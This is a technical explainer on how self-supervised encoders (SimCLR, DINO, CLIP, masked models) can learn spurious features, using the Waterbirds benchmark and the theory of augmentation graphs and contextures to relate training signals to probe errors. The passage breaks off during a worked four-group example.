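# Representation quality in self-supervised models: how errors in learned structure lead to wrong generalisations

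## Self-supervised models, their representations and what makes one good

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The answers to the training task come from the data itself, such as the hidden part of an image, the next word of a text, or which altered images come from the same photograph. These answers are rarely needed for their own sake, so people usually keep the encoder, the trained network that turns an input into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the input's representation, or embedding. "Representation" can also mean the arrangement of all these vectors, including which inputs lie close together or far apart and along which directions they differ.

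Engineers then reuse the encoder for downstream tasks, usually with few labels. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's vectors will tend to give the same answer for two inputs whose vectors are nearly the same, so an encoder that groups inputs based on the wrong features can cause errors in every later use. Since the training task uses no labels, a low training loss does not rule out this problem.

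The Waterbirds dataset is a concrete example. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The downstream task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so there are enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

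A linear probe is the way to use an encoder here that takes the least compute. The encoder stays fixed, each labelled photograph becomes a vector $h$, and a linear classifier learns weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w \cdot h + c$ is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder on the labels, so the representation changes too. A fine-tuned model's errors may therefore come from the labelled data as much as from pretraining. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network. It classified every training image correctly and scored 97.3% on average at test time, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. It had fitted the rare training photographs without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

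### The main training tasks

Contrastive learning works on positive pairs, two inputs that training treats as similar. SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, makes a pair by applying random alterations (augmentations), such as cropping and recolouring, to one photograph twice. The two results are views of that photograph. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau)}$$

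where $z$ and $z^+$ are the vectors of the two views, the sum runs over $z^+$ and the vectors of the other images in the batch (the negatives), sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how heavily the closest negatives count. Any property that both views share and most other images lack will lower this loss, and a forest background can do so as well as a beak. The choice of augmentations therefore matters a great deal; theorists describe its effect with an augmentation graph, which links two views by the probability that one photograph yields both.

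Other methods match views without negatives. They need another way to prevent collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same vector and so matches all pairs perfectly. SimSiam (2020) passes one view's vector through a small extra network and holds the other view's vector fixed during each update, which prevents collapse in practice. Barlow Twins (2021) measures the correlation, across a batch, between each number in one view's vector and each number in the other's. It pushes the correlation towards one for numbers in the same position and towards zero for all other pairs, so each number should stay stable when the image is altered, without duplicating the others. DINO (2021) trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's, and adjusts the teacher's output to guard against collapse. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are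 Meta's later encoders in this line.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains on images paired with the text that accompanied them on the web. One encoder handles images, another handles text, and training makes the embeddings of true pairs more similar than those of mismatched pairs in the same batch. People wrote the captions, so CLIP is self-supervised only in a broad sense. CLIP can also classify images with no further training (zero-shot classification). The user embeds a short description of each class and picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's.

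The remaining family of methods trains models to predict missing parts of their input. A masked autoencoder hides most of the patches of an image, encodes the rest, and uses a second network to reconstruct the hidden pixels. Language models predict missing text, either masked words, as in BERT, or the next token, as in the GPT series. Inputs that call for similar predictions tend to get similar internal vectors, even though the training objective doesn't specify which inputs are similar.

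### Four meanings of "quality"

The usual measure of a representation's quality is average probe accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) uses it to evaluate the encoder's global quality. It trains a linear layer on the encoder's features for the training images of ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, and measures the layer's accuracy on the validation images. The test takes little compute and makes encoders easy to compare, but it doesn't show how the errors are distributed across images or classes.

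Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, with each group defined by a combination of class and background. On Waterbirds, it can be far lower than average accuracy, because Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training set, and waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are both rare. A classifier that labelled every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird would score about 95% on that average and 0% on both rare groups. Getting every waterbird on land wrong lowers the average by only 1.2 points.

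Real probes come close to this. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that an ordinary linear probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder has 93.5% average accuracy but 7.9% on the worst group. The encoder alone doesn't determine worst-group accuracy, though, and *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports 61.4% for a probe on a CLIP ResNet. Differences in how long or how tightly each probe was fitted may explain some of the gap. Sagawa and colleagues' own network had 6.7% accuracy on its worst group after one pass through the data and 60.0% after 300, with average accuracy above 93% both times.

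Accuracy on Waterbirds also depends on the encoder. *$A^2$* (2026) reports 90.9% average and 78.7% worst-group accuracy with a DINOv2 encoder of 21 million parameters, and 98.0% and 94.9% with one of 1.1 billion. These results use central crops, which suit Waterbirds because its birds tend to be in the middle of the frame. Random crops lowered the small encoder's accuracy to 70.7% average and 32.4% worst-group. Waterbirds is now more useful as an illustration than as a test of the largest encoders.

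The third sense of quality is transfer, or how well one encoder serves tasks that nobody had in mind during training. *DINOv3* measures it on twelve further datasets with fine-grained categories. The ranking of encoders can change from one task to the next. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to several pretrained encoders and compared their accuracy on the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, a network trained on ImageNet with labels led with 84.3%, against 78.8% for SimCLR. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading cue, the same labelled network came last with 79.4%, while SimCLR reached 87.2%.

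A stricter requirement is fidelity to how the data were generated, meaning that the main directions of the representation correspond to the factors that produced the input. Researchers can check this only when they know those factors. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, therefore drew cartoon scenes from lists of numbers, twelve of which set the positions of people and animals. A linear probe on DINOv3 recovered the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting the DINOv3 vector from the positions. The $R^2$ was 0.18, so most of the variation in the vector has no linear relation to the positions. With an untrained network of the same architecture, a well-tuned probe still reached 0.66, but the reverse regression reached only 0.02.

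Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because no twelve factors could have explained more than 61% of the variance in one of the two drawing styles. The positions explained about a third of that maximum. A low backward score is also not a defect in itself, since an encoder meant for many tasks should represent more than the twelve positions. But the experiment does show that probe accuracy and fidelity can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 encoders, the forward score rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the backward score fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

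### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the right answer on the downstream task. In the Waterbirds dataset, the core features are the bird's anatomy and plumage. A spurious feature, such as the background, is correlated with the core feature in the training data but does not determine the answer.

Both definitions depend on the task. Suppose a park service wants to sort the same photographs by habitat. The background is now the core feature and the bird is the spurious one, so a classifier that relies on gulls to detect water will fail on photographs of gulls in the forest. Someone examining an unlabelled dataset can therefore list its correlations, but can't identify which features are spurious until a task is chosen.

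When training uses labels, a rule based only on the background mislabels the 56 waterbirds on land. This raises the training loss, and a method given the group labels can put extra weight on those errors. Sagawa and colleagues did this by training on whichever group currently had the highest loss. With a strong penalty on the network's weights, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.3% under ordinary training to 84.6%. Self-supervised training has no labelling errors to reweight. If a photograph shows a gull in a forest, the model can match its two views by the trees just as well as by the gull. For the unlabelled case, Hamidieh and colleagues define spurious features as those that correlate strongly with core features in most examples but are of no use downstream, which still requires someone to specify the downstream task.

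The same difficulty is older than neural encoders. In *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, a tutorial on recovering what several recordings of one event have in common, Karakasis and Saad (2026) give the example of recording a speaker's tongue movements and voice together. The two recordings share the sound being spoken, but also the speaker's identity, age and speaking rate. Pairing the recordings isolates these shared factors together, and a few labels then pick out the one that a task needs. They also warn that two transformed views can agree because of the transformations alone, without any common factor, which applies directly to augmentations.

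On this account, an encoder should keep every shared factor, and training the probe should select which ones to use. This works only if the encoder represents each factor in a form the probe can use.

### Three ways a feature can fail the task

A toy formula separates the possibilities. Let $b$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $s$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and suppose the encoder produces

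$$h = b\,u + s\,v$$

where $u$ is the direction in which the bird type moves the vector and $v$ the direction in which the background moves it.

The bird is *absent* if $u$ is zero. A gull and a sparrow in the same forest then get the same vector, and no classifier can tell them apart. Hamidieh and colleagues came close to this case when they trained SimSiam from scratch on the Waterbirds images and fitted a linear probe on a balanced subset, where the background did not predict the bird type. The probe scored 50.7% on average and 48.3% on its worst group, both close to chance. (A probe that followed the background would have done very well on the common groups and very badly on the rare ones.) The tiny training set is probably much of the reason, since a larger SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet reached 79.3% on the worst group. The bird type could also be present in a nonlinear form that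 a linear probe misses. But if a feature really is absent, fixing the problem requires changing the pretraining data, the augmentations or the training task.

The bird is *outweighed* if $u$ exists but is much shorter than $v$. Fitting a probe normally includes a penalty on the size of its weights, and a short direction needs large weights to have any effect. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make this exact: once all directions are rescaled to equal variance, the penalty becomes

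$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $v_j$ here is the probe's reliance on direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the representation along it, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the background direction is five times as long as the bird direction, relying on the bird costs 25 times as much. The probe then takes the background, which is right for 95% of the training images anyway.

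A better readout can recover an outweighed feature without any change to the encoder. *Refining Skewed Perceptions* compared two probes on the same CLIP vision transformer. An ordinary probe had 72.3% accuracy on the worst group, while a probe fitted on equal numbers from each group had 85.7%, with almost the same average accuracy. Both probes used the same representation, so it already contained the information needed for the improvement. Holstege and colleagues got a similar gain of 13.5 points on Waterbirds, without any group labels, by whitening the representation, which means rescaling its directions to equal variance. However, they had first fine-tuned their encoder on the Waterbirds labels, so their result is weaker evidence about representations produced by self-supervised pretraining alone.

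The bird is *entangled* with the background if neither can be changed or read separately from the other. In the toy formula, this happens when $u$ and $v$ point the same way. If $v$ is longer, the four groups fall on a single line in the order landbird on land, waterbird on land, landbird on water, waterbird on water. The bird types alternate, so no threshold separates them, even if the labels are perfectly balanced. Rescaling the line doesn't help, and deleting the background direction also deletes the information about the bird.

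Entanglement may also explain another result in *Refining Skewed Perceptions*, which tried to project the background out of CLIP's image vectors before zero-shot classification. Using a vector taken from each photograph's actual background raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 55.5%. Using one taken from the words for land and water lowered it to 17.5%, possibly because the text vector for water also encodes much of the waterbird concept. Handling entanglement requires either changing the representation, through further training or a transformation that gives bird and background separate directions, or using a nonlinear classifier with enough examples of the rare groups to learn the alternating pattern.

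## How the training signal decides which inputs count as similar

The argument that links self-supervised training to wrong generalisations on later tasks has three premises:

1. The training signal fixes a similarity between inputs before anyone has chosen a downstream task.
2. A well-trained encoder keeps the strongest directions of that similarity and drops the rest.
3. A simple readout, fitted on few labels, extends those labels along the directions that the encoder kept.

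If these premises are right, an encoder can fail a task even if its training went perfectly. The task may need a feature that contributes little to the training similarity, so the encoder drops it. Or the labels may correlate with a spurious feature that contributes a lot to that similarity, so the readout relies on it. Theorists have proved idealised versions of the premises, and researchers mainly disagree about whether real networks keep the directions that the theory predicts.

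### The augmentation graph

For contrastive learning, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe the similarity as a graph. Its nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from all possible photographs. Write $\bar x$ for a photograph and $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar x)$ for the probability that augmentation turns it into the view $x$. The edge between two views has the weight

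$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar x)\right]$$

which is the probability that a randomly drawn photograph yields $x$ and $x'$ as its two views. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight near zero, because almost no photograph yields both. Two crops that differ slightly in colour have a positive weight. No labels enter the calculation. The photographs and the augmentations determine every weight.

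Photographs of two very different gulls may have no view in common, but a chain of intermediate photographs can still connect them if each shares views with the next. The intermediate photographs don't have to be in the training set. Two photographs in a real dataset almost never share a view, so a graph built from the dataset alone would have almost no edges. HaoChen and colleagues therefore build the graph from the whole population of possible images. Training on a finite dataset can approximate this graph only because a network tends to treat nearby inputs alike.

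Some views are more common than others. To correct for this, let $w_x = \sum_{x'} w_{xx'}$ be the total weight at $x$ and divide:

$$\bar A_{xx'} = \frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}}$$

This is the normalised adjacency matrix. Each of its eigenvectors (after the same correction for common views) assigns a number to every view, and the eigenvalue measures how well the numbers agree across positive pairs. The two views of a photograph always get the same number if the eigenvalue is 1, and their numbers are uncorrelated if it is 0. These eigenvectors are the "directions" of the similarity, and the eigenvalues are their strengths.

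Suppose only four views exist: a gull's head, a gull's wing, a sparrow's head and a sparrow's wing. Each photograph can yield two of them, with equal probability. For 40% of photographs these are the two gull crops, and for another 40% they are the two sparrow crops. The remaining 20% show both birds and yield one crop of each, with the four combinations equally common. Then $\bar A$ has 0.5 on its diagonal, 0.4 between two crops of the same species and 0.05 between crops of different species. Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The direction with eigenvalue 1 is trivial because it gives every view the same number. The direction with 0.8 separates gulls from sparrows, and the two with 0.1 separate heads from wings, one for each species.

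### From the graph to a loss

An encoder with $k$ outputs can't store the whole matrix, so it has to approximate it. HaoChen and colleagues start from the problem

$$\min_F \left\lVert \bar A - F F^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

where $F$ has one row for each view and $k$ columns. A classical result on low-rank approximation, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, gives the answer. The best $F$ consists of the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation.

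The number of possible views is astronomically large, so nobody can compute $F$ directly. Instead, let a network $f$ produce the rows, with $u_x = \sqrt{w_x}\, f(x)$ as the row for view $x$. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_{x,x'} \left( \frac{w_{xx'}^2}{w_x w_{x'}} - 2\,w_{xx'}\, f(x)\cdot f(x') + w_x w_{x'} \left(f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^2 \right)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the network. In the middle term, $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair, so the sum is an average over positive pairs. In the last term, $w_x w_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing the two views independently. Up to a constant, the matrix problem is therefore the same as minimising

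$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

where $x^+$ is a second view of the same photograph and $x^-$ is an independently drawn view. This is the spectral contrastive loss. It rewards agreement within positive pairs just as SimCLR's loss does, but it penalises similarity to other images through an average of squares rather than the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Strictly speaking, the theory is about a close relative of SimCLR.

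With two outputs, the best encoder for the four crops keeps the trivial direction and the one that separates the species. The approximation error is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. An encoder that kept one of the head-or-wing directions in place of the species would have an error of $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.65$. So the lowest possible loss gives a gull's head and a gull's wing the same vector. In the terms of the Waterbirds formula, that feature is absent. (When photographs differ in both bird and background, the same arithmetic decides which of the two an encoder keeps.)

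### When a probe is certain to work

HaoChen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error of the best linear probe. It depends on two quantities.

The first is $\alpha$, which measures how often augmentation removes the information that identifies a photograph's class. Some classifier must be able to recover the class from a single view with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. If a crop of a gull photograph contains only sea, nobody can identify the bird from it, so such crops raise $\alpha$.

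The other quantity, $\rho$, measures how well connected each cluster of the graph is. For any set of views, take the fraction of its edge weight that leads out of the set. Now split the whole graph into several groups and look at the group with the largest such fraction. If the graph has $m$ natural clusters, any split into $m+1$ groups has to cut through one of them, and $\rho$ is a lower limit on that largest fraction, however cleverly one makes the split. Provided the encoder has more than $2m$ outputs, at least twice as many as there are classes, and reaches the minimum of the loss,

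$$\text{probe error} \le \tilde O\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors in the number of outputs. Halving $\rho$ quadruples the bound.

In a random walk over views, each step moves from one view to another that the same photograph could have produced. Intuitively, the guarantee is useful when the walk visits most of the class it started in long before it enters another. A class can also consist of several clusters with hardly any edges between them, as dog breeds may. A probe can still assign all the breeds to "dog", as long as the encoder has enough outputs to represent the clusters.

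Stronger augmentation can raise both $\rho$ and $\alpha$. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when the data form separate clusters and the augmentation adds a little Gaussian noise, $\rho$ grows at least in proportion to the amount of noise. But too much noise makes views from different classes coincide, which raises $\alpha$.

The graph alone determines $\rho$, but $\alpha$ also depends on the task's labels, so one encoder can have a strong guarantee for one task and none for another. If training uses randomly recoloured views, for example, $\alpha$ may be small for classifying species but large for classifying plumage colour.

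### Contexts other than augmentation

Augmented photographs are only one kind of training signal. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, extend the theory to any method that learns from the association between an input $X$ and a context variable $A$. The context can be an altered view of the input, a label, a caption, or a neighbouring node in a graph. Training examples come from a joint distribution of $X$ and $A$, and this distribution defines the expectation operator

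$$(Tg)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(A) \mid x\right]$$

The operator takes any function $g$ of the context and returns the average value of $g$ for each input. If that average is the same for every input, then knowing the input does not help predict $g$.

The operator's singular functions come in pairs, with a function $\mu_i$ of the input and a function $\nu_i$ of the context that satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\nu_i(A) \mid x] = s_i\,\mu_i(x)$. The singular value $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the correlation between the two functions, except for the trivial constant pair, which the theory excludes. Finding the top singular functions is the analogue of principal component analysis for the association between input and context. When the context is an augmented view, the eigenvalues of the augmentation graph are $s_i^2$, so the gull-or-sparrow direction in the example has $s = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$.

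Zhai and colleagues say that an encoder with $d$ outputs "learns the contexture" if its outputs span the same space as the top $d$ singular functions. They prove that minimising the spectral contrastive loss achieves this, as does minimising a loss without negatives that pulls positive pairs together while forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance. Barlow Twins is similar to the second loss. Under ideal training, negatives matter less than the choice of positive pairs, since both losses lead to the same space. The theorem doesn't apply directly to SimSiam or DINO, which prevent collapse by other means.

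### Compatible and incompatible tasks

The theory also gives a measure of how well a context suits a task. Write the task's target as $f = \sum_i u_i \mu_i$, leaving out the constant part. Its compatibility with the context is

$$\mathrm{comp}(f) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\ge1} s_i^2 u_i^2}{\sum_{i\ge1} u_i^2}}$$

This is the root mean square of the singular values, weighted by how much of the target lies along each direction. A target that lies entirely along strong directions has a compatibility near 1. Zhai and colleagues motivate the definition with a thought experiment in which a learner sees only the corrupted context $a$ and the label of the original input. If compatibility is high, some function of $a$ averages out to the right answer and varies little between contexts of the same input. If compatibility is low, that function varies so much that it's hard to learn.

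For a range of high compatibilities, they prove that an encoder minimises the worst-case probe error if and only if it learns the contexture. For targets with unit variance and compatibility of at least $c$, that worst-case squared error is

$$\frac{s_1^2 - c^2}{s_1^2 - s_{d+1}^2}$$

The formula follows from the hardest target at a given compatibility. That target puts part of its variance on the strongest direction, which keeps its compatibility up, and the rest on direction $d+1$, the first one the encoder dropped. The error equals the share of variance on that dropped direction.

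Suppose $s_1 = 0.95$, $s_2 = 0.8$ and $s_{d+1} = 0.3$. The best encoder leaves at most 11% of the variance unexplained for any target with a compatibility of at least 0.9. At a compatibility of 0.5, every encoder with $d$ outputs leaves at least 80% unexplained for some target. An encoder can therefore be optimal for tasks that match the context and still fail on others, because any encoder of limited size has to lose accuracy on some tasks that don't match.

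Some tasks with low compatibility can still be solved. If someone knows the target in advance, they can make it one of the encoder's outputs and get no error. A target can also lie entirely along the weakest direction that the encoder kept, where its compatibility is low but a probe with enough labels can still predict it perfectly. Waterbirds could be such a case if training makes the background a strong direction and the bird a weak one that the encoder barely keeps.

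### Masking and next-token prediction

In masked training, the context is the input with parts hidden. Zhai and colleagues analyse an encoder that receives this masked input and a linear decoder that reconstructs the original under squared error. The encoder that minimises this error again keeps the top directions of a similarity, but the loss changes the similarity by adding what they call a loss kernel, here the inner product between original inputs. Their formula implies that two masked images count as similar when their average completions are similar, pixel by pixel. A feature that changes many pixels therefore has more influence than one that changes a few, regardless of its importance for later tasks.

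Practical systems differ from this model. A masked autoencoder for images uses a deep network as its decoder, and BERT predicts words with a cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the right word) rather than squared error. The theorem identifies the kind of similarity that masking induces, but not the exact directions these systems keep.

The case for next-token prediction is weaker. Zhai's (2025) doctoral thesis, also called *Contextures*, lists GPT-style training as an example of the theory, with a text as the input and its first $k$ tokens as the context. This shows that the task can be described in the theory's terms, but doesn't prove that training a language model recovers the top singular functions.

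The closest theorem for language models is one that Zhai and colleagues prove for classification, if we treat the text so far as the input and the next token as its label. Under squared error, the similarity between two texts is $\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(a \mid x')$, where $a$ runs over possible next tokens, so two texts are similar when the same next tokens are likely to follow both. But language models minimise cross-entropy, and users often take vectors from layers far from the output, so the theory is a useful analogy for these models rather than an established result.

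### Do real networks keep these directions?

Everything so far assumes that the network can represent the best solution and that training finds it. Zhai and colleagues tested this on the abalone dataset, a small table of shellfish measurements. The context was one of each example's 30 nearest neighbours, and the dataset was small enough to compute the top 128 directions exactly. A fully connected network trained without negatives came close to them, with a canonical correlation (which compares the spaces that two representations span) of up to about 0.9. Zhai and colleagues use this result to argue that larger models bring diminishing returns. It also shows that a network can approximate the theoretical solution on a small table with a simple context, a much simpler setting than a vision transformer trained on photographs.

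Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, had already raised a more basic objection. Their simplest example uses inputs made of many coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first few coordinates only. Augmentation leaves those alone and shrinks all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. This looks like an ideal augmentation, since it disturbs only what the task doesn't need. They compared several encoders:

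| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand to suit the task | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed by hand to defeat the task | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of two encoders with the same loss, one can thus be perfect and the other useless, and the linear encoder has nearly perfect accuracy despite having the highest loss of all. This happens because shrinking a coordinate doesn't change its sign, so no two inputs share a view. Each input is therefore a separate component of the augmentation graph with its own eigenvalue of 1, and there are far more components than encoder outputs. These eigenvalues are tied for the largest, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the directions that match the label. Saunshi and colleagues prove this in general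 for balanced classes. When no two inputs share a view and the encoder has few outputs relative to the number of inputs, one can shuffle its vectors among the inputs to get an encoder with an equal or lower loss and nearly chance accuracy. HaoChen and colleagues' bound still holds, but it guarantees nothing because $\rho$ is zero.

It is harder to say whether ordinary photographs are in this situation. For each class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images a new view came from. With SimCLR's augmentations, accuracy averaged above 99.5% across the classes. They conclude that the views of different images hardly overlap in practice. However, HaoChen and colleagues had already said that images in a dataset almost never share views. Their theory needs connections through all the images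 that could exist, and telling 5,000 of them apart doesn't rule those connections out. Nobody can inspect the population graph directly, so the assumption that it is well connected remains hard to verify.

In experiments on real networks, the effect of architecture varied. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations on CIFAR-10, a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network built from simple fully connected layers) had much the same relation between loss and accuracy. The differences grew when Saunshi and colleagues removed random cropping and flipping. They then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image that identified it and survived augmentation. The transformer and the Mixer used these pixels to reach a much lower loss, but their downstream accuracy fell almost to chance. The ResNet didn't use the pixels and still worked, though its loss was higher.

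The same pattern appeared with text. On a set of news articles in four topics, a model that only averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy under every augmentation tested. A transformer trained on views with 30% of the words missing reached a very low contrastive loss but failed to classify the articles by topic. When the two views were halves of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network did badly, and adding the full article as a possible view fixed the problem for both models. The theory of overlapping views would not predict this, because including the unaltered text makes overlap between articles less likely.

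### Building the architecture into the theory

HaoChen and Ma (2022) accept the objection and revise the theory in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. They argue that what matters is how many of a graph's clusters the network can separate, even though the graph may contain an enormous number of them.

This explains the example with shrinking coordinates. A linear function that gives the same output for all views of an input has to ignore the coordinates that augmentation shrinks. It can't single out one island, so the only tied directions it can represent are the useful ones. In a slightly modified version of the example, where the label depends on one of the undisturbed coordinates, HaoChen and Ma prove that a linear encoder needs only as many outputs as there are undisturbed coordinates for a probe to solve the task with no error. If the encoder could be any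 function, then for an input with $d$ coordinates, some minimiser of the loss would fail the task whenever the encoder had $2^{d-1}$ outputs or fewer.

In the general version, a family of networks has to satisfy two conditions. It must contain an encoder that assigns each cluster its own output. It must also be unable to split any of these clusters further without separating many positive pairs. To measure the latter, take any output $g$ that the family can produce and compare how much it differs within positive pairs to how much it differs between random members of the cluster $S$:

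$$Q_S(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x) - g(x^+))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x) - g(x'))^2\right]}$$

Let $\beta$ be a lower bound on this ratio across all clusters and all available functions, and let $\alpha$ now be the probability that a positive pair crosses from one cluster to another. If the clusters have similar sizes and match the downstream classes, the probe's squared error is at most about $\alpha/\beta$. A more flexible architecture can split more clusters, which lowers $\beta$ and weakens the guarantee.

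HaoChen and Ma tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by measuring how closely positive pairs can agree when a network has to produce $m$ uncorrelated outputs. With 10 outputs, the average disagreement ranged from 0.053 for a ResNet-101 to 0.131 for a ResNet-18. With 300, it ranged from 0.340 for a Wide ResNet to 0.521 for the ResNet-18. They call the test crude, but take the results as a sign that the networks can form ten well-separated groups but not hundreds. Some increase is inevitable because each further output has to use a direction on which positive pairs agree less, so only the size of the increase is evidence.

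The revised theory's theorems require the number of outputs to equal the number of clusters (or directions) that the network can represent. With more outputs, the encoder may fill the extra ones with the wrong features and omit some of the right ones, and practical encoders usually have plenty of outputs. The theory also leaves out the optimiser. In Saunshi and colleagues' table, adding weight decay to the same two-layer network raised accuracy from 74.1% to 89.5% with almost no change in the loss. We should therefore qualify the premise about strong directions. An encoder keeps the strongest directions among those that its architecture can represent and its training procedure finds, and we can't identify these from the loss alone.

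### What the readout does with the kept directions

A probe tends to give the same answer for inputs with nearly the same vector, so a few labels can be enough to train it. HaoChen and colleagues show that the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to the number of outputs.

With unlimited labels, only the space that the outputs span matters, because a probe can undo any rescaling. The relative lengths of the directions also matter when there are few labels and the probe is penalised for large weights. Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, point out that the usual training objectives recover the space but not the order or importance of its directions. They argue that a probe should penalise weak directions more heavily, and that scaling each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue achieves this.

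This is good advice for a task that is compatible with the context, but it could be harmful for Waterbirds. If the background is the stronger direction, the scaling makes it even easier for the probe to rely on the background. Whitening, which Holstege and colleagues used to improve worst-group accuracy, instead gives every direction equal variance. Which scaling is better depends on whether the core feature is strong or weak in the pretraining similarity, which can't be determined without knowing the task.

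Full fine-tuning is not restricted to the kept directions, because the network can compute a dropped feature from the pixels again. The probe bounds above don't cover this case, and Zhai's thesis uses only linear probes. But labels are also a context, so the contexture theory suggests that with abundant labels and an expressive network, two inputs would count as similar after fine-tuning when they have the same label, and the similarity from pretraining would no longer matter.

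Downstream tasks rarely have that many labels. A few labelled examples constrain the network's outputs only on those inputs, so many different networks fit them equally well. Which one fine-tuning finds depends on the optimiser, the architecture and the initial weights. If the pretrained encoder has a long background direction and a short bird direction, using the background may take a smaller change to the weights, so fine-tuning could preserve the similarities learned in pretraining. This is a hypothesis about optimisation and has to be tested with experiments, not the theorems above.

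The labels can also bring in a spurious correlation of their own. In Waterbirds, the label context itself associates waterbirds with water.

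## How a spurious correlation enters the representation

Augmentation can give the background a stronger direction in the representation than the bird, even when the two are uncorrelated in the unlabelled photographs. This happens when it destroys evidence of the bird more often than evidence of the background. Cropping may well do so, since almost any crop of a gull at sea contains some water, but many crops cut off the bill or miss the gull altogether. Hamidieh and colleagues analyse the effect with a simplified augmentation graph and the spectral contrastive loss. A numerical example of such a graph shows how the effect leads to wrong answers on a later task.

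### A graph with four groups

Take waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land, with a quarter of the photographs in each of the four groups. Bird and background are then independent. Treat all views in a group as interchangeable, and assign each view to the group it looks like, so a crop that loses a gull's bill and webbed feet may count as a landbird. If one view of a positive pair belongs to a given group, the other view has these probabilities:

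| The other view shows | Probability |
|---|---|
| the same bird type and background | 0.70 |
| the other bird type, same background | 0.18 |
| the same bird type, other background | 0.08 |
| the other bird type and the other background | 0.04 |

Hamidieh and colleagues define *spurious connectivity* as links between groups that share the spurious feature but differ in class (0.18 here). They define *invariant connectivity* as links between groups that share the class but differ in the spurious feature (0.08 here).

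Because the groups have equal sizes, these probabilities are also the entries of the normalised adjacency matrix. With $b = \pm 1$ for the bird type and $s = \pm 1$ for the background, as before, the eigenvectors are the constant, $s$, $b$ and the product $bs$. To find an eigenvalue, add the probabilities of the changes that leave the eigenvector's sign alone and subtract the others:

$$
\begin{aligned}
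\text{constant:}\quad & 0.70+0.18+0.08+0.04 = 1\\
\text{background } s:\quad & 0.70+0.18-0.08-0.04 = 0.76\\
\text{class } b:\quad & 0.70-0.18+0.08-0.04 = 0.56\\
\text{product } bs:\quad & 0.70-0.18-0.08+0.04 = 0.48
\end{aligned}
$$

The gap between background and class is $2 \times (0.18 - 0.08) = 0.20$, so only the two connectivities decide which feature is stronger. (Hamidieh and colleagues switch the symbols for the two connectivities between their definition and their lemma, so anyone checking the result should start from the graph.)

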